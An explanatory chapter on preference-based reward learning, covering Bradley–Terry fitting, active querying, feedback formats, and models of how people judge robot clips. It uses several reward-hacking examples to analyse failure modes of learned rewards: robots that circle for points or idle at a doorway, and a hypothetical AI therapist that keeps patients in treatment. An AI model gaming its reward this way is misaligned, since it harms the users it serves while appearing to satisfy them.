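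Even attentive users score inconsistently, and an agent that keeps learning after the user leaves can keep learning from those inconsistencies. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) tries to prevent this by converting live scores into comparisons between moments that are close together in time. Suppose a user gives a robot 0.8 for a clumsy turn in the first minute and 0.5 for a better one in the tenth, because by then they expect more. A model fitted to the raw scores would favour the clumsy turn. Comparing each turn only with others from the same minute largely cancels out the change in the user's standards. In the more complex tasks, agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on detailed rewards written by experts.

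## Learning a reward from comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* converted users' scores into comparisons. A designer can instead ask users directly which of two options they prefer. Users then don't have to rate consistently from one day to the next, which people find hard. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a simulated robot arm's attempts and often gave different ratings to attempts with almost the same return. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that ratings can still be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and that the value of a comparison depends heavily on which two options the user sees.

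A choice also doesn't show how strongly the user prefers one option, or whether they like either. Someone who picks a small spill over a large one has not approved of spills, and, as Lambert notes, both chatbot responses in a pair may be wrong. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) gives this as the reason a reward model can require thousands of answers.

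### The Bradley–Terry model

To get a reward from choices, the designer has to assume how the two are related. The usual assumption is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Only the difference in reward matters. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts that the user will choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts 73%, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Conversely, if a user prefers A 75% of the time, the difference is ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1. Under this model, people make mistakes mostly when the rewards are close. Real mistakes don't always follow this pattern, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that limited attention can produce answers that no single reward explains.

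For a robot, r(A) is usually the undiscounted return of a trajectory, and for a chat assistant it is the reward for a response. The designer fits the reward by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Here p is the predicted probability that the user prefers A, and y is 1 if they chose A and 0 if they chose B. If the model predicted 73% for A, the loss is 0.31 when the user chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. Training changes the predicted difference in proportion to y − p, so choosing B moves it by 0.73 units and choosing A moves it by 0.27. This is logistic regression on differences in reward, a connection that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces to work from 1988.

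### Four questions about spills

Suppose the designer of the drinks robot wants to know how a user weighs speed against spills. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which trip the robot takes, so the designer sets the penalty for a time step at 1 and estimates w, the penalty for a spill. In each question, the user chooses between a quick trip with a spill and a clean trip that takes k steps longer. The clean trip's reward is higher by w − k, and the formula converts this difference into the probability that the user chooses the clean trip.

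The designer starts with four possible values of w and considers them equally likely. After each answer, the designer multiplies the probability of each value by the chance of getting that answer if that value were correct, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Extra steps for a clean trip | User's choice | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 | w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any question) | | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
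| 4 | Clean | 2% | 13% | 37% | 48% |
| 6 | Quick | 4% | 23% | 49% | 23% |
| 3 | Clean | 1% | 15% | 55% | 29% |
| 8 | Quick | 1% | 17% | 59% | 24% |

This user would wait four steps to avoid a spill but not six, so a spill penalty of 5 fits best. The other values together keep about 41% of the probability because the model assumes people sometimes choose the option they like less. The best guess is a weight of −1 for each step and −5 for each spill, close to the −4 per spill that the designer originally wrote by hand.

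### What comparisons leave undetermined

If every comparison is between two options in the same situation, the designer can add a constant to both rewards without changing any prediction. For a chat assistant, each prompt can have its own constant, so a poem with a reward of 3 is not necessarily better than a tax explanation with a reward of 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, whether its probabilities are accurate, and how a system trained on it behaves. The constants cancel out in GRPO training, which subtracts the average reward of the responses to each prompt.

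Suppose the user compares only ten-step clips. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds 20 to both clips, so the model fits the answers exactly as well as before. But each step now earns the robot 1 point instead of costing it 1, and a robot that can choose when to finish will circle the coffee table to collect more points. This is the positive circuits problem again, and even perfectly consistent answers about ten-step clips would not reveal the problem. The four questions above avoid it because they compare complete trips of different lengths.

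Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward open unless the designer assumes how noisy the answers are. A more general form of the model multiplies the difference in reward by a number β, which is higher for users who choose more consistently:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

Doubling every weight and halving β gives the same probabilities. The designer set the penalty for each step at 1 and left out β, which implied that the user would choose a trip one step quicker, but otherwise identical, 73% of the time. Someone who notices every second would choose the quicker trip more often.

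With few answers, this ambiguity can let the weights grow without limit. If the designer doubles the weights to −2 and −10 and keeps β at 1, the total loss on the four answers falls from 0.80 to 0.27, because all four answers agree with the weights and larger weights make the predictions more confident. Each further doubling reduces the loss again, although the robot's choice of trip never changes. The designer therefore has to restrict the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires them to add up to 1, which makes it possible to estimate the noise separately if the comparisons are varied enough. If the noise can also differ from one response to the next, choices alone no longer determine the reward even up to a constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this by adding two measurements, called anchors, of each response on its own.

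The scale of the learned reward matters when a designer combines it with another term. When training chat assistants, for example, designers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so doubling the reward halves the penalty's relative weight.

### From game clips to chat assistants

Statisticians studied the Bradley–Terry model for decades before it was used to train chatbots. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* describes a 1973 version that predicts an option's score from its features, much as in the spill example. Christiano and colleagues later applied this approach to deep reinforcement learning in their Atari work, using a neural network in place of a few weights. They also trained several reward models at once and preferred to ask people about clips on which the models disagreed.

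Lambert describes how companies now collect comparisons for training chat assistants. A worker reads two responses and marks a preference on a scale, such as one from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no tie, but reduced each answer to a choice between A and B before fitting the reward model. Companies prefer to compare responses from their current models, because other models write differently. Meta did this in 14 stages for Llama 2. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, and teams often have to discard much of the early data. Many teams use AI judges to avoid this expense. For some tasks they can also build comparisons automatically, for example by pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

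Some methods train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as the reward for a response, where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the original model and β now sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and uses it to adjust the policy directly. *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026) describes methods for choosing which comparisons to collect for DPO.

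### Choosing the next question

Few users will answer hundreds of questions about drinks, so it matters which pairs they see. The standard approach keeps a range of plausible rewards, as in the table of spill costs, and picks the question whose answer should narrow that range most. Its expected information is

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction under each reward),

where H measures the uncertainty of an answer in bits. H is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is high if the designer cannot predict the answer. The second is low if the user will find the answer easy. A good question has both properties.

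| First question for the drinks robot | Average predicted chance of a clean trip | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| A clean trip that takes 4 more steps | 50% | 0.44 bits |
| A clean trip that takes 10 more steps | 1% | 0.02 bits |
| Two identical clean trips | (no difference) | 0 bits |

The second question is nearly useless because almost any user would refuse to wait ten steps. The third is entirely useless, even though its answer is unpredictable, because both answers are equally likely whatever the spill penalty is. Once the user has accepted a delay of four steps, the most informative question is about a delay of five.

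An older rule, volume removal, often produced pairs like the third. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) shows examples in which users could hardly tell the two trajectories apart. In its experiments, people rated questions chosen for expected information as significantly easier, and simulated users gave fewer wrong answers to them.

Choosing questions carefully can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, at least in simulation. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) counted how many comparisons a simulated robot needed to predict preferences with 10% error. It needed 958 with random questions, 563 with questions chosen for expected information, and 413 with a newer rule called Boundary Lookahead. The reward model also mattered, since a linear model never reached 10% error however many questions were asked. Even 413 comparisons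 are a lot to ask of one person. People in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) took an average of 2.8 seconds to choose between two options. At that rate, 413 answers would take 19 minutes, and watching 413 pairs of robot trips would take far longer.

### Asking about what the robot was not taught

Robots often start with information from demonstrations, which can be misleading. A user who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee may be careful to avoid the laptop but forget to keep the mug away from people. The robot might infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and its first few questions to the user would serve to correct this mistake.

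In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) sort the features of a task into three groups before the robot asks its first question. For features the user taught well, the robot keeps the weights it inferred from the demonstrations. For features the user neglected, it discards what it inferred and treats all weights as equally plausible. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have weights near zero. The rule for choosing questions can stay the same, because most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features.

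In simulations with two carrying tasks, the robot's best trajectories scored 13.0% higher than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell users which feature it was unsure about and ask them to focus on it. Twelve people tried four versions of the coffee task, with and without these explanations and with and without the new starting weights, answering ten questions for each of two neglected features. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they helped more in combination. People found the questions easier with explanations and reported less workload, but they did not significantly prefer having them when they ranked the four versions.

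The study is small, and Merker and colleagues made the task easier than it would be at home. They told participants which four goals to pursue and told the robot which feature was neglected. A robot that must infer the neglected feature will sometimes choose the wrong one. In the simulations, this mistake hurt performance until the user had answered enough questions to replace the discarded weights.

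Explanations can also remove the information that the robot needs most. If the drinks robot says "I'm unsure about spills, so please focus on spills", the user will pick the clean trip whether it takes four extra steps or forty. The robot will learn that spills are bad but not how much delay the user would accept to avoid one. Similarly, in the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first but the reward later got worse. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others. Merker and colleagues suggest gradually widening the user's attention to other features as the robot learns, but they have not tested this. For the drinks robot, the explanation could mention both spills and delay from the start.

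Participants compared simulated trips because arbitrary ones would be unsafe for a real arm to carry out. Filtering out the dangerous trips could solve this problem, but Merker and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on acceptable behaviour will give too much reward to behaviour people would reject.

### Faster estimates for neural networks

With four possible spill costs, the designer can calculate the expected information by hand. A neural reward model has thousands of parameters or more, so nobody can list all the plausible settings. Designers usually train an ensemble of several separate networks instead and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but they have to retrain every network after each new answer.

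Zhou and Biyik track the uncertainty in only 200 numbers, which they convert into settings for the whole network. They update these numbers with an extended Kalman filter, which revises an estimate after each new answer without reprocessing the old ones. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, their method ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and over 40 times as fast as the slowest alternative. It predicted new choices at least as well as the other methods.

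In the main experiments, a program generated the answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, so they had exactly the kind of noise that the method assumes. When Zhou and Biyik used many crowd workers instead, none of the methods predicted the answers well, which they attribute to differences between the workers. Policies trained on each method's rewards also performed about equally. The main benefit therefore seems to be speed, which matters if a user is waiting for the next question.

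### When informative questions look like no progress

A question that is informative for the robot can discourage the user. Suppose the robot has inferred with near certainty that the user minds a spill as much as five steps of delay. Its most informative question is still a comparison between a trip with a spill and a clean trip that takes five steps longer, which the user dislikes about equally. The robot may already be able to make a quick, clean trip, but the user never sees one.

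*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains this effect geometrically. Options are informative only if they have about the same reward under the robot's current estimate. As the estimate improves, the options become about equally good for the user, and in the paper's model their rewards end up near zero. One alternative is CMA-ES, a search method that samples new options around the best ones so far. The options get better over time, but many look alike, which makes them hard to rank. The paper's method, CMA-ES-IG, samples in the same way, but then groups similar options and shows the user one from the centre of each group.

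Fourteen people used all three methods to teach a robot arm to hand them objects and to teach a small tabletop robot to express emotions. They ranked three movements at a time.

| Method | Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | Ease of use (0–8) | Overall rank (0–2, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |

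The new method was the clear favourite, although the differences on the first two scales are modest. These ratings measure people's experience of teaching the robot, and the study did not measure how accurately the robot learned their preferences. In simulations with known preferences, choosing questions for expected information was more accurate with four or eight features, and CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG also took about 5 milliseconds to prepare a question, compared with more than 6 seconds for expected information. A designer with only a few features could keep choosing questions for expected information and show the robot's current best trip after every few questions. Dennler and colleagues' interface had a button for showing the current best trip.

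Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, tested how much a system can learn about new users from eight questions about app screens, which take two or three minutes to answer. The system used the answers to estimate which earlier users each person most resembled. In a study with 12 people, the screens it chose won 60% of their comparisons. Screens that an AI judge chose from the same candidates, using each person's written description of their taste, won 51%. However, in an earlier test on existing data, the system predicted 61.1% of choices correctly before asking the user anything and 62.1% after eight answers. Most of its advantage may therefore have come from what earlier users liked. The study with 12 people had no version that skipped the eight questions, so it could not test this.

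### Choices, rankings, sliders and ties

Designers can also get more information from each question by allowing a wider range of answers. The number of possible answers limits how much information a question can provide, while the user's effort depends largely on how many options they have to look at.

| Format | Options to look at | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
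| A, B or about equal | 2 | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Slider with 11 positions | 2 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Ranking of three | 3 | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 24 | 4.6 bits |

Real answers carry less information than the maximum possible because users are inconsistent and the designer can partly predict what they will choose. For example, the answer to the first question about spills carried 0.44 bits.

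To learn from a ranking, Dennler and colleagues treat it as a series of choices. The user picks the best option from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three trips have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning* counts a choice between two options as one unit of effort and a ranking of k options as k units. A ranking of three yields slightly less information per unit than a choice, and a ranking of four slightly more. But per option viewed, a ranking of three yields 0.9 bits and a choice only 0.5. Rankings therefore suit robot videos, which take longer to watch than to sort. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), nearly all the experts gave more preferences when they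 compared groups of behaviours on an interactive display than when they compared pairs. Agents trained on the group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on pairs.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six feedback formats with 360 people, who guided a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. People who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than those who chose between two. Rankings took longer per round than choices, but in the news task they took about the same time per option. Ou and colleagues recommend a ranking in which users can also show how far apart the options are, but their results support this only in part. By the program's own estimate of user satisfaction, this format did best for photos, but for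 news it was no better than plain rankings and worse than simple choices.

A slider lets users give more information without having to see more options. A user can indicate that they only slightly prefer the clean trip, which suggests that they consider the spill only slightly worse than the delay. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, found in simulations and two user studies that robots learned more effectively from slider feedback than from strict choices.

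People use scales of preference strength very differently. Peng and colleagues had 20 people compare the same 600 pairs of screens on a four-point scale. One person chose "much better" for 0.17% of the pairs and another for 93.67%. A reward model that treated "much better" as the same difference in reward for everyone would be badly wrong about both. The designer can estimate a separate scale for each user, but this takes more answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method in which users say which of two comparisons is easier, so that they judge strength only against their own other answers. The method it proposes infers relative strength from data recorded along with each answer, with no extra effort from the user.

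An "about equal" option is the simplest addition and probably the most useful for the effort. If the user says that a spill and a five-step delay are about equally bad, the robot learns that the penalty for a spill should equal about five steps of delay. A forced choice would show only which of the two is probably worse. Allowing ties also spares users from guessing. In Ou and colleagues' study, people who had to rank options without ties clicked "I don't know" more often than those who could mark ties and distances.

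The interface should keep these two answers separate, because a user who did not notice the spill has no view on how much it matters. Ou and colleagues offered both buttons but discarded ties before fitting preferences, since their algorithm could not use them. One simple way to use a tie is to set y to 0.5 in the cross-entropy loss, which moves the two rewards closer together. An answer of "I don't know" should leave the reward unchanged, and the robot can show the trips again with the carpet in view.

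## What a person's choice reveals

To fit a reward to someone's choices, a designer has to make an assumption about how that person chose. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, but it doesn't specify what people score. For clips of a robot, designers usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. If people do something else, the designer can get the wrong reward even from an unlimited supply of careful answers.

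### Three ways to score a clip

Suppose the drinks robot is in the hall with a full glass. A clear route to the sofa takes five steps. A shortcut takes three, but it crosses a floor full of toys, where the robot trips half the time. When it trips, it spills the drink and needs seven more steps to fetch and deliver another. As before, the reward is −1 for each step, −4 for a spill and +10 for a delivery.

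A user compares two clips, each two steps long. In one, the robot crosses the toys without tripping and stops one step from the sofa. In the other, it takes the clear route and stops three steps from the sofa. The user might score the clips in three ways:

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Both clips score −2.
- Regret measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define it as the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps of the clip, where V* and Q* are values under the best policy. The clear route is the best choice, worth 10 − 5 = 5, so its regret is 0. The shortcut is worth 7 if the robot stays upright and 10 − 9 − 4 = −3 if it trips. That averages 2, so its regret is 3.
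- Anticipated value is the partial return plus the reward that the user expects after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose this model and call the score the bootstrapped return. The shortcut scores −2 + 9 = 7 and the clear route −2 + 7 = 5.

| Model | Shortcut | Clear route | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Either, 50% each |
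| Regret (lower is better) | 3 | 0 | Clear route, 95% |
| Anticipated value | 7 | 5 | Shortcut, 88% |

When asked "Which clip do you prefer?", someone who thinks the robot was reckless will choose the clear route, and someone who is thirsty may choose the shortcut. Both answers are sensible. Suppose the user keeps choosing the clear route and the designer assumes the choices reflect partial return, the total reward within each clip. The fitted reward then has to match the choices using only what happens in those two steps, so it will give the robot points for stepping on clear floor, which the user never wanted for its own sake.

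Regret and anticipated value disagree here because of luck. If the result of every action is certain, the regret of a clip is V*(s₀) − (partial return + V*(s_T)), where s₀ is its first state and s_T its last. Both models then predict the same choice between two clips with the same start, provided the user judges the future correctly. Partial return also predicts that choice if both clips show complete trips, because no reward remains to anticipate. The earlier questions about spills and delays compared complete trips, so the answers mean the same thing under all three models if the user treats each outcome as certain.

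### A delivery game with 50 people

Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of partial return with two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is about to hit a brick wall but has not yet lost any reward. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. Partial return therefore favours the first clip.

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could answer "same" or "can't tell" instead of choosing one. The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers, as well as everyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812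 answers from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss on new answers | Equivalent probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted the answers slightly better. No model can score below 0.69 when a person answers "same", which limits how well any of them can do. A separate test also supports regret as the better predictor. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's position.

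Knox and colleagues then used each model to fit a reward and computed the best policy for that reward. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies nearly always earned more. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve the partial return model's results, and without that part, its policies did worse than random movement.

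The result of every action in the game was certain, so the study cannot show whether people judge the robot's decisions or the outcomes they expect. The players also knew the true reward, which users of a real robot would have to work out.

Regret also has a theoretical advantage. If users judge clips by partial return, their choices between equally long clips cannot rule out the inflated step reward that sent the robot circling the coffee table. Choices based on regret can rule it out, because walking to the sofa has positive regret under that reward, so a preference for the walk contradicts it. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

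A disadvantage of the regret model is that the optimal value function V* changes whenever the reward does, so the designer has to keep re-estimating it during fitting. The model also assumes that people can estimate how far each action falls short of the best one. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret that assumes less about what people know. Researchers also use regret to simulate people's answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does so because answers based on partial return don't match human judgements.

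The choice of preference model has mattered less for chat assistants because developers mostly compare complete responses. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the models largely coincide for such comparisons. The models differ when people judge unfinished work. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), people judge a partial line of reasoning by imagining how it will continue.

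### Users with mistaken beliefs

The regret model assumes that users can recognise good behaviour, but Marklund and Van Roy give an example of a user who can't. The user wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so the user prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. An algorithm that assumes regret and uses the real layout can explain this choice only by placing a large reward on the left. One that assumes anticipated value can attribute the choice to the user's expectations and leave the reward at the treasure.

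The method fits two functions to the user's choices, a reward r and an expected value V, and trains the agent only on r. V captures the user's beliefs, right or wrong. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r then ranks behaviour as the user would, under two conditions. Some reward must be able to represent the user's goal, and the user must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

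The table shows whether unlimited answers guarantee a suitable reward. In the two regret rows, the algorithm has an accurate model of the environment.

| How the user chooses | Designer assumes partial return | Designer assumes regret | Designer assumes anticipated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
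| Anticipated value | No | No | Yes |

Anticipated value is the safest of the three assumptions, but it needs a lot of data. In a simulation with two users who shared a goal but held different beliefs, the method recovered the same reward from both, using roughly 15,000 comparisons for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the expected future then cancels out. The drinks robot's designer could use this by comparing a fast, noisy approach with a slow, quiet one that ends at the same doorway.

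### When a means becomes an end

Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to distinguish ends, which people want for their own sake, from means. If Alice eats vegetables only for her health, an assistant that treats them as an end will cook more of them when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

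Reward learning makes this mistake, treating value as reward, when people anticipate the future but the designer assumes they judge by partial return, the sum of rewards within each option shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a user compares single steps from the same starting point and chooses by anticipated value, then with enough varied comparisons the learned reward equals the value function V plus a constant. The robot is then rewarded for every step it stays in a promising position. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards only changes in position.

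Their main example has three states, which the drinks robot can illustrate:

- In the kitchen, the reward is 0. If the robot tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, perhaps because it has to wait for an order.
- At the doorway with a drink, the reward is −1. Moving on always leads to a delivery, and staying keeps the robot at the doorway.
- A delivery has a large reward M, after which the robot always returns to the kitchen.

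Let ε = 0.01 and M = 100. A robot that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the kitchen, one at the doorway and one on the delivery. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the doorway a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for a delivery. Under this reward, making deliveries earns (5 + 100) / 102 ≈ 1.03 per step, while staying at the doorway earns 5 per step. The robot will therefore stand at the doorway forever and never deliver its drink. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can earn.

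| Reward used in training | Kitchen | Doorway | Delivery | Average if it delivers | Average if it stays at the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Small error | 0 | 5 | 100 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Value in place of reward | 0 | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 |

Any doorway reward above about 0.99 has the same effect. If orders came at half of all steps, the doorway reward would have to exceed 33 to have that effect, so the error is this damaging here mainly because deliveries are rare.

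Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates reward and value if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*, with β above 0 and at most 1.

In the drinks example, a β of just over 2% is enough to keep the robot at the doorway. The theorem covers any fixed minimum for β, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1. When the learned reward is V itself, M only needs to be slightly above 1, so the failure occurs for almost any delivery worth making.

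The theorem applies only to this three-state task. Marklund and colleagues also expect that their definition of conflation is too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They leave a general theorem to future work, but predict similar failures wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

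In a 2018 study, an agent played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Another example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder whose reward is learned from choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for one minute, then gradually increases the time. The AI might keep asking for single minutes, because a cured patient would stop providing them.

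### Choices from different menus

People reveal what they want in many ways besides comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a choice from a menu. The designer specifies the set of options C that the person could have chosen, and a function ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of choosing c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / (the sum of exp(β r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C).

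Here β again measures how consistently the person chooses. With two clips on the menu, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

| What the user does | Menu | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a clip | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstrates a trip | Every trip the user could have shown | The trip itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
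| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Standing still from then on, or finishing the plan |
| Praises or criticises | Praise or criticism | What the robot did, or what the user expected |

Suppose the robot is about to cross the pale rug, two steps from the sofa, and the user switches it off. The robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the reward for crossing. Standing still for two steps scores −2, while finishing the trip scores 8 plus the reward for the rug. If that reward is −10, the two options are equally good and the user would switch the robot off half the time. If it is 0, the chance with β = 1 is about 1 in 22,000, and at +10 it is far smaller. The robot therefore becomes more than 99.9% sure that the user wants it to keep off the rug.

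But the user may have switched it off because the phone rang. The menu doesn't include that possibility, so the robot draws a confident conclusion from an irrelevant event. A lower β offers some protection, because at β = 0.1 the same press makes the robot only 56% sure. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that designers can get an unstated menu wrong, and that a robot with a poor model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

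A good menu can also prevent mistakes. A robot that stands still has literally obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water". But if the menu includes "Stay where you are", the robot can infer that a user who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

Using one formula for every kind of feedback lets the robot combine the evidence by multiplying probabilities. The robot can also choose which kind to request. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The user's choice of feedback is also evidence. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have nudged its arm has probably seen something seriously wrong.

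### Asking why

A designer can rule out some explanations for a choice by asking users for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a simulated robot that handled one of two cubes. The preferred clip always showed it handling the larger cube, which had the same colour throughout each task. A reward model could therefore predict every answer from colour alone. Some models also received the reason for the preference, which was that the cube was larger.

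Their method uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. The stricter of two versions trains the reward model to explain the choice through differences along this direction, and pushes the remaining differences in reward towards zero. The table shows how often each model predicted the right choice in the picking task after the researchers swapped the colours.

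| Test | No reasons | Reasons as an extra training signal | Reasons with the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical data, trained on two tasks | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Images, trained on two tasks | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
| Images, trained on four tasks | 53.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |

A score of 16.7% is much worse than guessing, which suggests that the model had mostly learned the colour. The method still works when only a quarter of the pairs have reasons. In that case, a model trained on numerical data scored 78.3%.

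A program supplied the reasons in these experiments, and they were always correct. Real users may give vague reasons, or name a means instead of their goal. If a user prefers a clip "because the robot was nearly at the sofa", the designer still has to ask why that matters. Otherwise, the robot may learn to wait near the sofa.

### Changing the question

Designers can also try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to do this without changing what people wanted from the agent. Showing people the regret or partial return of each clip brought their answers close to the chosen model, but a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward. Training people to follow a model also worked well, but not when they had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question is the easiest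 method, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

For the two clips in the hall, a designer could ask "In which clip did the robot make better decisions?" and assume the answers reflect regret. If the designer wanted answers that reflect anticipated value, they could ask "Which clip leaves the robot in a better position?" Either question is clearer than "Which do you prefer?", but the designer would need to test whether people answer it on the assumed basis.

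### Users who are still finding out what they like

A new user of a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best, so their early choices can be a poor guide to their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a user's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

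What a user's choices reveal depends on how the user learns. Suppose an observer can assume only that the user's choices improve until, on average, they are almost as good as always choosing the favourite. The observer can then do nearly as well as the user by recommending whatever the user chose last. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the total loss from this rule is at most 1 more than the user's own loss from experimenting. But the observer cannot learn the rest of the user's preferences, because someone who always watches thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy every genre equally.

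The observer can learn more from a user who sometimes picks genres besides their favorite, favoring the ones they like better. Suppose the user's estimates of their own enjoyment become accurate, and they choose each genre with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated enjoyment). The observer can then infer how much more the user enjoys one genre than another from how often they choose each. If β = 1 and the user watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, thrillers are worth ln(0.6 / 0.3) ≈ 0.69 more than comedies and ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 1.79 more than documentaries. The user's early experiments distort these frequencies, but the distortion shrinks as they make more choices.

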